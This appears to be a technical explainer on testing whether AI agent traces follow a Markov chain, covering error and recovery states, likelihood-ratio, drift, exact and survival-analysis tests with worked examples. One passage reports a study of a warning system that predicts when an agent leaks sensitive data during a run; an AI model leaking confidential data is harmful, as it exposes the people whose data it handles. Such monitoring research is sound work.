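# Testing the Markov assumption in agent traces: do earlier errors make later errors more likely?

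## What the Markov assumption says about an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. At each step it chooses an action, such as opening a web page or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again. A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run on one task. Agents make mistakes and repair some of them, so forecasting how often a 100-step run will succeed requires a model of how errors begin and end.

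A Markov chain is about the simplest model of a run that allows for repaired errors. It treats the run as movement between a few states and assumes that the chance of each next move depends only on the present state. Software engineers have used Markov chains to estimate the reliability of ordinary programs since around 1980, and researchers now fit them to agent traces. The assumption is particularly doubtful for language models because the input at each step contains the model's earlier output, including its mistakes. A run with three repaired mistakes may therefore behave differently from a run with none.

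### From a trace to a table of probabilities

Four states are enough for most purposes. A run is on track while it has no unrepaired mistake, and in the error state while it has one. It ends as finished or failed. Both of these states are absorbing, meaning a run never leaves them once it enters.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking up a flight. At step 3 the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. The run was on track for steps 1 and 2, in the error state for steps 3 to 7, and on track again at step 8. Those eight steps contain one transition from on track to on track, one from on track to error, four from error to error, and one from error to on track.

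A transition probability is the chance that a run in one state will be in a given state at the next step. It is calculated by adding up such counts over many traces and dividing each total by the number of moves out of the same starting state. The probabilities form a table with one row per current state, and each row sums to 1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes software that automates this procedure. The software groups similar steps under labels such as planning, tool call and retry, counts the moves between them, and adds success and failure as absorbing states.

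The labels can describe kinds of action instead of errors. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports a table of moves between kinds of action in 347 agent tasks. After an execution step, the agent continued executing 68.0% of the time and switched to verifying its work 2.1% of the time. The table is useful, but it isn't evidence for the Markov assumption, because you can make such a table from any sequence, whether or not the process behind it is Markov.

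### Independence, the Markov assumption and time-homogeneity

People often run three different claims together. Write Xₜ for the state of a run at step t.

Independence of steps means that nothing about the run so far changes the chances, not even its present state:

P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₁) = P(Xₜ₊₁ = j)

A common rough argument about long tasks rests on this claim. If each step is right with probability p, a run of N steps contains no mistakes with probability pᴺ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when p is 0.99, this probability drops below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and states that it assumes step accuracy is independent and constant and the model never corrects itself.

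The Markov assumption is weaker. The present state may matter as much as it likes, but given the present state, earlier states do not change the chances of what comes next:

P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₁) = P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i)

Time-homogeneity means that the probabilities do not drift. They are the same early and late in a run:

P(Xₜ₊₁ = j | Xₜ = i) = pᵢⱼ at every step t

Definitions often state the last two conditions together, as Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) do in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, so they are easy to mistake for one condition. But a process can meet one without the other. For example, an agent's chance of a mistake might rise from 0.02 at step 1 to 0.10 at step 50, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Its steps are independent, and therefore Markov, but they are not time-homogeneous. A single table that pools the counts from all fifty steps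 would give an average error rate that is too high for the start of the run and too low for the end.

### A Markov chain in which errors cluster

In a simple example that ignores finishing and failing, a run is either on track or in error. A run that is on track has a 0.05 chance of being in error at the next step. A run in error has a 0.4 chance of being back on track at the next step, and so a 0.6 chance of still being in error.

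Errors in traces from this chain come in bunches. A run is twelve times as likely to be in the error state if it was there one step earlier (probability 0.6 rather than 0.05), so errors at successive steps are not independent. On average, a run spends 20 steps on track and then 2.5 in error, so it is in the error state about 11% of the time.

The chain is still Markov. Some on-track runs have just repaired a mistake, some have repaired six and some have never made one, but the chance of entering the error state next is 0.05 for all of them. After a step in error, the chance of being in the error state stays above its 0.11 average for a while: it is 0.38 after two steps, 0.16 after five and close to the average after ten. The transition probabilities in the table produce this decline without any memory beyond the present state.

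So errors can follow errors even if the Markov assumption holds. A fair test compares runs that have the same present state but different pasts.

Now change one thing. Once a run has repaired two errors, let its chance of entering the error state rise from 0.05 to 0.12.

| Present state | Errors repaired so far | Chance of the error state next: original chain | Chance of the error state next: changed chain |
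|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0 or 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| On track | 2 or more | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Error state | any number | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Two runs can now both be on track at the same step and still face different risks of error, so the Markov assumption fails. In the long run, the share of time spent in error rises from 11% to 23%.

The changed chain also produces apparent drift. A run takes 45 steps on average to complete its second repair. Among runs that are on track, the share that have completed two repairs therefore grows with the step number, and the average entry probability rises from 0.05 towards 0.12. Someone who compared early steps with late ones would conclude that the agent gets worse with time, although the rule doesn't depend on the step number.

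### Step errors and the error state

A step error is a step done wrongly, whatever state it started from. A run is in an error state while it carries an unrepaired mistake. For example, in the task Sinha and colleagues gave their models, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each word, then keeps a running total as words come in. If it adds wrongly at turn 3 and correctly afterwards, every total from turn 3 on is wrong, but the run contains only one step error. Sinha and colleagues therefore count a step as correct if the update from the previous total is correct, even if the previous total was wrong. Engineers of dependable systems make a similar distinction. In the terms Wang and colleagues adopt, a fault is the candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to.

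Mixing the two up can make errors seem far more likely to cause later errors than they are. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, tested open-weight models on chains of up to eight tool calls, in which each call needs the output of the one before. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of its calls correctly when the researchers supplied a correct history and 18% when it worked from its own. Across all the models, none of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the fixed answer key. No model could have done better, because the tools computed their outputs with hidden constants, which left a model no way to work out the values in the key after a mistake.

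Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs, crediting a call if it continued correctly from the value the model had, even if that value was wrong. For the two models with enough data, accuracy was 15% and 32% lower in relative terms after a mistake than before one, instead of 100% lower under the original scoring. Although the intervals are wide (2% to 27%, and 7% to 50%) and the task only required copying arguments from the previous turn, most of the apparent drop came from one mistake being carried forward.

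The remainder could be self-conditioning, in which a model's own earlier errors, visible in its context, affect its later error rate. Experiments that edit the context can test for this directly. Self-conditioning would not necessarily break the Markov assumption. If the extra risk lasts exactly as long as the mistake stays unrepaired, the label "error state" already accounts for it. The assumption fails if the extra risk continues after the repair or depends on the number of earlier errors.

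Real agents often leave the error state. Duan and colleagues marked where each error began and ended in 1,259 traces from computer-use and web tasks, and 725 of the 1,403 errors ended in recovery without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on the computer-use tasks, as it would with a constant 0.4 chance of leaving per step, but the longest took 78. With any constant chance that yields a median of two, a recovery that slow would occur less than once in a billion errors. Either the chance of leaving falls the longer a run stays in error, which semi-Markov models allow for, or some errors are much harder to repair than others.

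### How much history the state can carry

Whether a process is Markov depends on what the state includes. A language model computes the probabilities of its next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text in its context window. If the state is that entire text, the Markov assumption holds by construction. Zekri and colleagues prove that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly Tᴷ states. Their toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 14 states. For GPT-3, they put the number of non-zero entries in the transition table at about 10 to the power 9,632. An agent's state would also have to include the files and web pages it acts on.

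Such a chain can't be analyzed statistically because the context grows at every step, so a trace practically never visits the same state twice and there are no repeated transitions to count. A test of the Markov assumption on agent traces therefore tests whether a coarse label such as "on track" summarizes thousands of tokens so well that no other fact about the past would improve the forecast.

If the label omits a fact that affects what happens next, one can add that fact to it. In the changed chain above, the missing fact is the number of repaired errors. Splitting each of the two states by whether the run has repaired zero, one, or at least two errors makes the process Markov again. The state "on track with two or more repairs" then has its own entry probability of 0.12. However, the same traces must now be used to estimate six probabilities instead of two, and some of the new states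 will be rare because only long runs reach them. Adding full recent states requires estimating even more probabilities. With five labels, a table has 20 free probabilities if the next label depends only on the present one, 100 if it also depends on the previous one, and 500 if it also depends on the one before that.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) included history in the state itself. They studied 357 traces of an agent that handled data, sent messages and administered systems, and tried to predict when it would leak something. Their state records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and the most powerful tool it has used, so once the agent reads a confidential file, the state reflects that for the rest of the run. They then reduced the state to five risk levels, and a chi-squared test still rejected the Markov assumption (p < 0.001). The current level alone predicted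 the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the last two levels and 83.6% for the last three.

When Dhodapkar and Pishori added the previous level to the state, giving a chain of 25 states, their warning system performed exactly as before, catching 94.7% of violations and raising false alarms on 11.8% of safe traces. Evidently the Markov assumption can be false without doing harm in a particular use. But the test set had only 38 traces with a violation, too few to reveal a modest gain. The traces also came from some kinds of task where violations were nearly universal and others where they were rare, and such a mixture can look like memory even when there is none.

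A plain count of errors may also be the wrong thing to add to the state. Duan and colleagues found that once an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. If the agent learned something from the earlier repair, the state should record which types of error it has already dealt with, and the run's history would be helping the agent. The figures cannot establish that the agent learned, since some types of error are easier to repair in the first place.

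### What a wrong assumption costs

Wang and colleagues use a small Markov chain to show why recovery matters. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. The parameters are illustrative, but this kind of estimate would be useful to a team deciding whether to invest in better error recovery.

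The calculation assumes that a repaired run is no more likely to be contaminated than one that was never contaminated. Suppose instead that the chance of contamination rises after two repairs from 0.03 to 0.072, the same factor as in the two-state example. Survival to 100 steps then falls from 0.64 to 0.55, a gap that could easily be missed, and survival to 300 steps falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A team that had fitted its table to 50-step traces, few of which contain two repairs, would overestimate survival to 300 steps almost threefold. It would overestimate how much recovery improves that survival by about the same factor, because hardly any run lasts 300 steps without recovery.

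## Testing for memory and drift with transition counts

With a few hundred traces, a team can check both the Markov assumption and time-homogeneity by counting transitions between states. If only the present state matters, then among steps that start from the same state, the next state should not depend on the previous one. If the transition probabilities don't drift, a table of transition frequencies from early steps should match one from late steps, apart from chance differences. Anderson and Goodman (1957) derived tests for both in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*. They worked with repeated observations of the same chain, which suits agents because a team usually has many runs of moderate length and rarely one very long run.

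### The likelihood-ratio test

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of moves from state i to state j across all traces, and nᵢ the number of moves out of state i. The share nᵢⱼ / nᵢ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the transition probability pᵢⱼ, the value that makes the recorded moves most probable. Chen (2026) derives it for many short chains in *Inference on Markov Chain*. The probabilities of separate traces multiply, so the estimate depends only on the total counts. Pooling the counts this way requires every trace to have the same transition probabilities.

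To look for memory, one makes a larger table that also takes account of the step before. Write nₕᵢⱼ for the number of times a run went from h to i to j, and p̂ₕᵢⱼ for the share of runs in i, having come from h, that moved on to j. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares this second-order table with the ordinary first-order one:

G² = 2 Σ nₕᵢⱼ ln(p̂ₕᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ)

The second-order table always fits the recorded moves at least as well as the first-order table, so G² is almost always above zero even when there is no memory. The test is whether G² is larger than chance would make it. With m states, the second-order table has m²(m − 1) free probabilities and the first-order table has m(m − 1). The difference, m(m − 1)², is the number of degrees of freedom. If all the runs follow a single first-order table and the counts are large, G² follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of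 degrees of freedom. The p-value is the chance of a G² at least as large as the observed one under those conditions.

G² is a sum of parts, one for each present state. With two states, on track and error, it has two degrees of freedom, one from each part. The error-state part compares errors that have just begun with older ones, so it gives a crude check on whether recovery becomes less likely with time. The on-track part tests whether having just recovered from an error changes the chance of another.

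### Errors after a recovery: a worked example

Suppose a researcher draws 1,100 on-track steps from a large set of traces, leaving out steps after which the run finished or failed. In 1,000 of them the run was also on track one step earlier, and in the other 100 it had just recovered from an error.

| State one step earlier | On-track steps | Error state next | On track next | Share leading to an error |
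|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Error state | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15.0% |
| Both | 1,100 | 65 | 1,035 | 5.9% |

If the earlier state made no difference, both groups would share the pooled rate of 65/1,100. That gives 59.09 expected errors in the larger group and 5.91 in the smaller one. Each observed count enters the statistic with the logarithm of its ratio to the expected count:

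G² = 2 × [50 ln(50/59.09) + 950 ln(950/940.91) + 15 ln(15/5.91) + 85 ln(85/94.09)]

G² = 2 × [−8.35 + 9.13 + 13.97 − 8.64] ≈ 12.2

With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in 5% of samples and above 12.2 in about 1 in 2,000. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, is 16.4 for the same table. The two statistics agree when counts are large, but they differ here because the smaller group has only six expected errors. The p-value is therefore rough, though both statistics would lead to the same decision.

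The result is good evidence that a first-order table with constant probabilities does not describe these on-track steps. The risk of an error just after a recovery was about three times the risk at other on-track steps.

The extra risk in the table does not establish that the earlier error caused the later one. In the flight search that Duan and colleagues describe, the agent reopened the airline's site after its mistake and faced the same form again. A confusing form would raise the risk at that point even if the context no longer contained any sign of the mistake. Most of the recoveries may also come from harder tasks, where errors are more likely anyway. Labeling repairs a step too early would produce the same pattern, because the old error would be counted as a new one. The table also does not show how long the extra risk lasts.

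A small p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. With a hundred times as many steps, even rates of 5.0% and 5.5% would differ significantly. Both rates belong in any write-up alongside the test.

### Absorbing states and impossible moves

The formula m(m − 1)² assumes that any state can follow any other. With four states (on track, error, finished and failed), it gives 36 degrees of freedom, which is far too many because finished and failed are absorbing.

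Pethel and Hahs (2013), in *Exact test for Markov order*, found the literature unclear on this point and gave a rule for it. Each present state contributes (a − 1) × (b − 1) degrees of freedom, where a is the number of states that come before it and b is the number that come after it. Two states can precede an on-track step and four can follow it, which gives 1 × 3 = 3. The error state also contributes 3 and the absorbing states contribute 0, so the total is 6. A G² of 20 is strong evidence of memory on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.003), but on the uncorrected 36 it is below the average expected by chance.

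Merging repeated labels causes a similar problem. If a researcher shortens "plan, plan, tool call" to "plan, tool call", no label can follow itself. Chatfield (1973), in *Statistical Inference Regarding Markov Chain Models*, discusses how the tests must change when successive outcomes always differ. With five labels, the rule above then gives 45 degrees of freedom instead of 80.

### Comparing early and late windows

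For drift, the researcher cuts the runs into T windows, such as steps 1–20, 21–40 and 41–60, and makes a separate first-order table for each. Write nᵢⱼ(w) and p̂ᵢⱼ(w) for the counts and estimates in window w. The statistic compares them with the pooled table:

G² = 2 Σ nᵢⱼ(w) ln(p̂ᵢⱼ(w) / p̂ᵢⱼ)

The drift test has (T − 1)m(m − 1) degrees of freedom for T windows and m states if every transition is possible. In the four-state model, only the on-track and error rows have probabilities to estimate, and each has three free ones. Three windows therefore give 2 × 6 = 12 degrees of freedom, compared with 24 from the general formula.

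The 1,100 steps from the worked example might divide like this:

| Window | Errors after an on-track step | Errors after a recovery | Errors at all on-track steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–20 | 19 of 490 (3.9%) | 1 of 10 (10.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Steps 21–40 | 20 of 365 (5.5%) | 4 of 35 (11.4%) | 24 of 400 (6.0%) |
| Steps 41–60 | 11 of 145 (7.6%) | 10 of 55 (18.2%) | 21 of 200 (10.5%) |

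The last column gives a G² of 9.9 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.007), so the same steps fail the tests for both drift and memory. Part of the earlier result came from timing, since more than half of the recoveries fall in the last window, where the error rate is higher for all steps. Repeating the memory test within each window and adding up the results lowers G² from 12.2 to 6.7, now on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.08).

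Drift alone does not explain these results. The rate after a recovery is more than twice the other rate in all three windows, and a one-degree-of-freedom test for a common shift in one direction still rejects the null hypothesis (p = 0.006). The upward trend in the second column is ambiguous, because a risk that grows with the number of repairs would also look like drift. Only long runs reach the last window, so the tasks there may also be harder.

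Real data often fail both tests. In *Tests of Markov Order and Homogeneity in a Markov Chain*, Jonsson (2011) used a three-state model to study how patients on sick leave returned to work. Jonsson suggests raising the chain's order one step at a time until the test no longer rejects it, and also testing for homogeneity. The patients' records pointed to a second-order chain whose transition probabilities changed over time, possibly becoming a homogeneous first-order chain towards the end of the period.

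The window test needs more caution than the memory test. In simulations by Tan and Yilmaz (2002), the test for dependence on earlier states performed well, but the test for time-homogeneity did poorly at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real change. The result also depends on the choice of windows, so it is best to choose them before looking at the error rates. Wide windows can hide a change by averaging over it, and narrow ones leave few counts in each cell.

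The same statistic can compare groups of runs, for example by using tasks in place of windows to test whether all tasks share one transition table. Bickenbach and Bode, in *Evaluating the Markov Property in Studies of Economic Convergence*, propose such tests across time and place. They show that incomes in the 48 contiguous US states clearly did not follow one common first-order process with constant probabilities, although most studies in that field had assumed they did.

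### Choosing an order with AIC and BIC

A researcher who wants to choose between tables of several orders can score each one by its fit, with a penalty for its size. The two usual scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the recorded moves under the fitted table), k is the number of free probabilities, and n is the number of moves. The table with the lowest score is selected. The software from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses AIC to choose between first and second order.

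In the worked example, splitting the on-track steps by the earlier state adds one probability and lowers −2ℓ by 12.2. The AIC penalty for the extra probability is 2 and the BIC penalty is ln 1,100, or 7.0, so both scores favor the split. They would disagree if this drop, G², were between 2 and 7. When there is no memory, G² exceeds 2 by chance about 16% of the time, however many traces the team collects, so AIC tends to choose too high an order. The BIC penalty grows with the amount of data. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, proved that for a chain of finite order, the order with the lowest BIC eventually becomes the true order as the sequence grows.

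That guarantee is less useful with the amounts of data teams have. With five labels, the second-order table has 80 more free probabilities than the first-order table. On 10,000 moves, G² must exceed 160 for AIC to favor the larger table and 737 for BIC to favor it, while the ordinary test rejects at 102. If the only memory in the process is a threefold rise in risk after a recovery, that effect adds 12.2 to G² in one cell of the comparison. The other 79 degrees of freedom add about 79 by chance, for a total near 91. This is below all three thresholds, so all three methods would probably miss the effect, although a direct comparison of two rates detects it easily.

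### Memory that lies further back

A second-order test adds only one earlier step to the first-order table. If errors have a cumulative effect, most of the relevant history comes before that step.

In 100-step runs of the earlier chain, where the chance of entering the error state rises from 0.05 to 0.12 once a run has repaired two errors, an on-track step leads to an error 11.0% of the time just after a recovery and 8.5% of the time otherwise. The gap is small because most on-track steps late in a run follow two or more repairs, whether or not the latest one just happened. A researcher would need about 160 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. Grouping the same steps by whether the run had already made at least two repairs gives the true rates of 5% and 12%, and fewer than ten runs would then be enough.

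Raising the order further is a poor way to find such memory. *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information* (2015) describes a way to measure how much information the state m steps ago adds about the present state once all the steps in between are known. For m = 2 this is the same comparison as the second-order test, since G² is the estimated information, in natural-log units, multiplied by twice the number of moves. Larger values of m reach further back but require a separate comparison for every pattern of intermediate steps. With two states and m = 10 there are 512 such patterns, and most of them would be rare or absent in a few hundred traces.

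It is more efficient to sort the steps by a feature of the history that might matter, such as the number of earlier errors or the time since the last one. Each feature gives a small table to which the same G² test applies. Because the number of earlier errors rises with the step number, the comparison should again be made within windows of steps.

### Sparse counts and steps from the same run

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of G², and the approximation can be very poor when many cells hold few counts. Pethel and Hahs tested this approximation for Pearson's statistic, using simulated four-state sequences. A test at the 5% level should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. With 400 observations, the test based on the chi-squared distribution rejected a true first-order hypothesis 9% of the time, a true third-order one 22% of the time, and a true fourth-order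 one 74% of the time. Because these false rejections overstate how much memory a sequence has, such a test would provide almost no evidence of long memory.

One remedy is a parametric bootstrap, which replaces the chi-squared distribution with a simulated one. The researcher fits the first-order table, uses it to generate as many artificial runs as there are real ones, and computes G² for the artificial set. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial sets with a G² at least as large as the real one. The comparison is much fairer because the artificial sets are as sparse as the real data. Cerqueti, Falbo and Pelizzari (2009) observe in *Optimal Dimension of Transition Probability Matrices for Markov Chain Bootstrapping* that bootstrap methods for Markov chains usually assume a one-step memory. That would be a weakness in a forecast, but it is appropriate here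 because one-step memory is the hypothesis under test. The method still assumes that all runs share one table.

Using several steps from the same run causes no problem if every run follows the same first-order table, because the test already allows for dependence on the present state. But if some runs are more error-prone than others throughout, 100 steps from 20 runs hold less information than 100 steps from 100 runs. Suppose the 100 post-recovery steps in the worked example come from 20 runs, five from each, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the 15% rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large as the simple formula gives. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates widens from 3–17 percentage points to about 0.5–19.5, even without a similar correction to the larger group.

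Resampling whole runs accounts for this correlation without estimating it. The researcher draws runs at random with replacement, keeps each one intact, recomputes the difference in rates, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This makes the interval's width more accurate but doesn't change its center. If most of the recoveries come from hard tasks, the estimated difference of 10 points is still too large as a measure of memory.

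### Reshuffling a run while keeping its transition counts

An exact test compares each run with rearrangements of itself that start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition. It doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation or assume that all runs share one transition table.

Pethel and Hahs illustrate this with a sequence of twelve zeros and ones. Here, 0 can stand for a step on track and 1 for a step in error. The sequence starts on track and ends in error, with four moves from on track to error, three from error to on track, one from on track to on track, and three from error to error. It therefore has four visits to each state, with five steps on track and seven in error. Any rearrangement with the same transition counts also has four visits to each state, and only the lengths of the visits change. Each visit needs at least one step, which leaves one on-track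 step and three error steps to distribute. The on-track step can go to any of four visits, and the error steps can be spread over the four error visits in 20 ways, so there are 80 arrangements.

With more states and longer runs, listing every arrangement is impractical. Pethel and Hahs instead generate arrangements at random, one step at a time. At each step, they pick the next state with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the sequence from there, which makes every arrangement equally likely. They count the completions with Whittle's formula, which gives the number of sequences with a particular set of transition counts. *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (Billingsley, 1961) has a short proof of the formula. In the example, 20 arrangements stay on track at the second step and 60 move into error, so the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4.

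To test a set of traces, the researcher reshuffles each run separately, computes a statistic for the whole set, and repeats this many times. Pethel and Hahs recommend at least 10,000 reshuffles. In their simulations, the exact test rejected true hypotheses at most about 5% of the time at every sequence length and order. With 100 observations, it detected second-order memory in 98% of sequences. But they had deliberately generated processes with strong memory, and detecting a modest rise in risk after an error would need far more data.

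*Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) extends the exact test to multiple sequences and allows any test statistic, not just G². Its analysis of wet and dry January days at Snoqualmie Falls suggests that the standard analysis may mislead. For agent traces, the statistic could be the difference in error rates between on-track steps with fewer than two earlier repairs and those with two or more. An exact test using this statistic is sensitive to cumulative memory, which a second-order comparison largely misses.

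The test also remains valid when runs have different transition tables, for a simple reason. Given its starting state, a run that follows a fixed first-order table has probability

P(run) = Π pᵢⱼ^nᵢⱼ

The order of the moves does not appear in this formula, so all arrangements with the same start and the same counts are equally probable, whatever the values of pᵢⱼ. The reshuffled versions of each run are therefore a fair comparison for that run, even if an easy task has an error chance of 0.01 per step and a hard one 0.20. Moves must be reshuffled only within a run, because mixing them between runs would make the test depend again on all runs sharing one table of transition probabilities.

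Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved a converse for recurrent processes, which keep returning to their starting state. If all arrangements with the same start and transition counts are equally probable, such a process is a mixture of Markov chains. Agent runs that finish or fail are not recurrent, but the exact test only requires that a Markov chain make these arrangements equally probable, which follows from the formula. Quintana and Newton (1998), in *Assessing the order of dependence for partially exchangeable binary data*, used the same property to build exact tests between any two orders of Markov dependence for sets of two-state sequences.

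The test gets this protection by using only the order of events inside each run, so it loses any evidence from comparing runs with many errors to runs with few. A run with no errors has only one arrangement and contributes nothing, and a run with a single repaired error contributes little.

A rejection also can't distinguish memory from drift, because the formula requires the probabilities to stay fixed throughout the run. For example, the eight-step runs OOOOEOEO and OEOEOOOO, where O is on track and E is the error state, have the same transition counts, so they are equally probable under any fixed table. If drift raises the chance of entering the error state from 0.02 for the first three moves to 0.10 afterwards, regardless of what has happened, the run with late errors becomes 32 times as probable as the other. If memory instead raises the chance from 0.02 to 0.10 after the first repair,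 regardless of the step number, the run with late errors is still more probable, by a factor of 1.3. Both processes put the long error-free stretches early, so with enough runs the exact test would reject in both cases. Separating them requires comparing runs that have reached the same step with different numbers of earlier errors, and the differences between runs matter again in that comparison.

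## Tests of the Markov assumption in multi-state survival analysis

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until events such as relapse or death, routinely compares subjects who have reached the same point in time. A cancer patient's risk of dying changes with the time since surgery, whether or not the rest of the patient's history matters. Medical statisticians therefore needed tests of the Markov assumption that work even when risks change over time and when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. Agent traces present both problems, because error rates may change during a run and many runs stop at a step limit.

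### Transition intensities and censoring

A multi-state model of a disease might have the states healthy, ill and dead, with a hazard for each possible move. Statisticians call these hazards transition intensities. For a patient in state l, the intensity of a move to state m at time t is

αₗₘ(t; Hₜ) = lim P(X(t + δ) = m | X(t−) = l, Hₜ) / δ, as δ shrinks to 0

Here X(t−) is the state just before t, and Hₜ is the patient's history up to then. Over a very short interval δ, the probability of moving from state l to state m is about αₗₘ × δ. Time in an agent trace is counted in whole steps, so the equivalent of αₗₘ is the transition probability at step t.

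Under the Markov assumption, the intensity no longer depends on the history and becomes αₗₘ(t), which can still vary with t in any way. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction for agents between the hazard averaged over all runs that survive to step t and the hazard given one run's history.

If a patient is still alive when the study closes, the researcher knows only that the patient survived until then. Statisticians call such a record censored. Discarding such records would make death look more common than it is, so survival methods keep each patient in every comparison up to the last observation. A run that reaches a 50-step limit without finishing or failing can be treated the same way, as 49 observed moves between steps and an unknown future. This requires that the reason for stopping carries no extra information about what the run would have done next. The condition holds for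 a fixed step limit but not when an operator cuts off runs that look hopeless.

Statisticians already had tests for the three-state model in which patients never recover. *General tests of the Markov property in multi-state models* (Titman and Putter, 2020) compared three approaches that also allow recovery. Tests on agent traces must allow it too, because agents can recover from errors.

### A Cox model with the time of entry

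A Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard, which can have any shape over time, by a factor that depends on covariates. To test the Markov assumption, Titman and Putter use the time tₗ at which the subject most recently entered its present state:

αₗₘ(t; tₗ) = α⁰ₗₘ(t) exp(θ tₗ)

If the process is Markov, θ is zero, because the hazard at time t does not depend on when the subject arrived.

Suppose two runs are both in the error state at step 30. One has been there since step 10 and the other since step 28. If θ is 0.05 for recovery, the later arrival has a recovery hazard exp(0.05 × 18) ≈ 2.5 times as high. Since both runs are at step 30, a later entry simply means less time in error. The algebra makes the same point:

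exp(θ tₗ) = exp(θ t) × exp(−θ(t − tₗ))

The baseline can take any shape in t, so it absorbs the first factor. The other factor lowers the hazard by about 5% for each step already spent in error. The test therefore targets a semi-Markov model whose hazards also change with t.

Drift does no harm because the method only compares subjects at the same moment. When run i makes the move at time t, the model gives the chance that it would be this run rather than another run at risk:

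exp(θ tₗ,ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θ tₗ,ₖ)

The sum covers all runs in state l at that time, including i. The baseline hazard multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels, and the fraction stays the same even if every run's hazard doubles late in the task. Multiplying the fractions for all observed moves gives the partial likelihood, and a likelihood-ratio test compares its value at the best-fitting θ with its value at θ = 0. The researcher can test one transition or combine them all. Health economists use the same method, which *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* calls a state-arrival extended model. In that paper's example, the history covariate led to a semi-Markov analysis.

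*markovMSM* (Soutinho and Meira-Machado) points out that the test assumes the covariate has a linear effect and hazards stay proportional over time, so it may miss memory that takes another form. For example, if an agent's chance of recovery rises for a few steps and then falls, the best-fitting θ could be close to zero.

Their colon cancer example shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of test. Of 929 patients, 468 had a recurrence, and 414 of those then died. A Cox test found no clear evidence that the time of recurrence affected the death rate afterwards (p = 0.15). A test that grouped patients by their state 180 days after surgery gave p = 0.047. A third test, which compares ordinary transition probabilities with landmark Aalen-Johansen estimates that do not need the Markov assumption, gave p = 0.006. The 180-day result alone is weak evidence, since the researchers could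 have chosen many other days, but the Cox result was not enough to conclude that the Markov assumption held.

### A score test for shared frailty

The Commenges-Andersen test looks for a frailty that affects all of a subject's transitions. Leaving out measured covariates, the model for subject i is

αₗₘ,ᵢ(t) = α⁰ₗₘ(t) exp(σεᵢ)

The unmeasured trait εᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets how much it matters. If σ is above zero, a subject's past helps predict its future even when its own process has no memory. A run that has already made six errors probably has a high ε, so its next error is likely to come sooner than average. An observer who can't measure ε will find that the process is not Markov.

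The test uses the slope of the likelihood at σ² = 0, so nobody has to fit the frailty model. Andersen, Klein and Zhang (1997), in *Testing For Center Effects In Multicenter Survival Studies*, note that it also avoids any choice of distribution for the frailty. A program from the Medical College of Wisconsin, *sas macro for score test of homogeneity for survival data*, shows how simple the statistic is:

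T = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² − D + C

Oᵢ is the number of events subject i had, and Eᵢ is the number expected from its time at risk if everyone shared the same hazards. D is the total number of events, and C is a correction for estimating those hazards from the same data. Without frailty, each Oᵢ varies around Eᵢ with a variance of about Eᵢ, so the squared deviations add up to roughly D and T is close to zero.

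If 100 runs have equal time at risk and 300 errors in total, each run has three expected errors. If half the runs made one error and half made five, the squared deviations add up to 400. Subtracting the 300 errors and adding the correction of 3 gives a T of 103, about 2.4 standard deviations above zero. For a multi-state model, the researcher calculates the expected counts separately for each transition and then adds up each run's deviations.

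The score test is more reliable for small groups than the more obvious approach of giving every group its own parameter and testing whether the parameters are all equal. Andersen and colleagues simulated both tests with 100 to 400 patients spread across 5, 10 or 20 medical centers. The separate-parameter test produced too many false positives when the centers were small, while the score test's rate stayed close to the nominal 5%. In their data on 609 leukemia patients from 60 centers, three versions of the separate-parameter test gave p-values of 0.008, 0.10 and 0.23, and the score test gave 0.996. A team with a few runs on each of many tasks also has many small groups, so it would do better with the score test.

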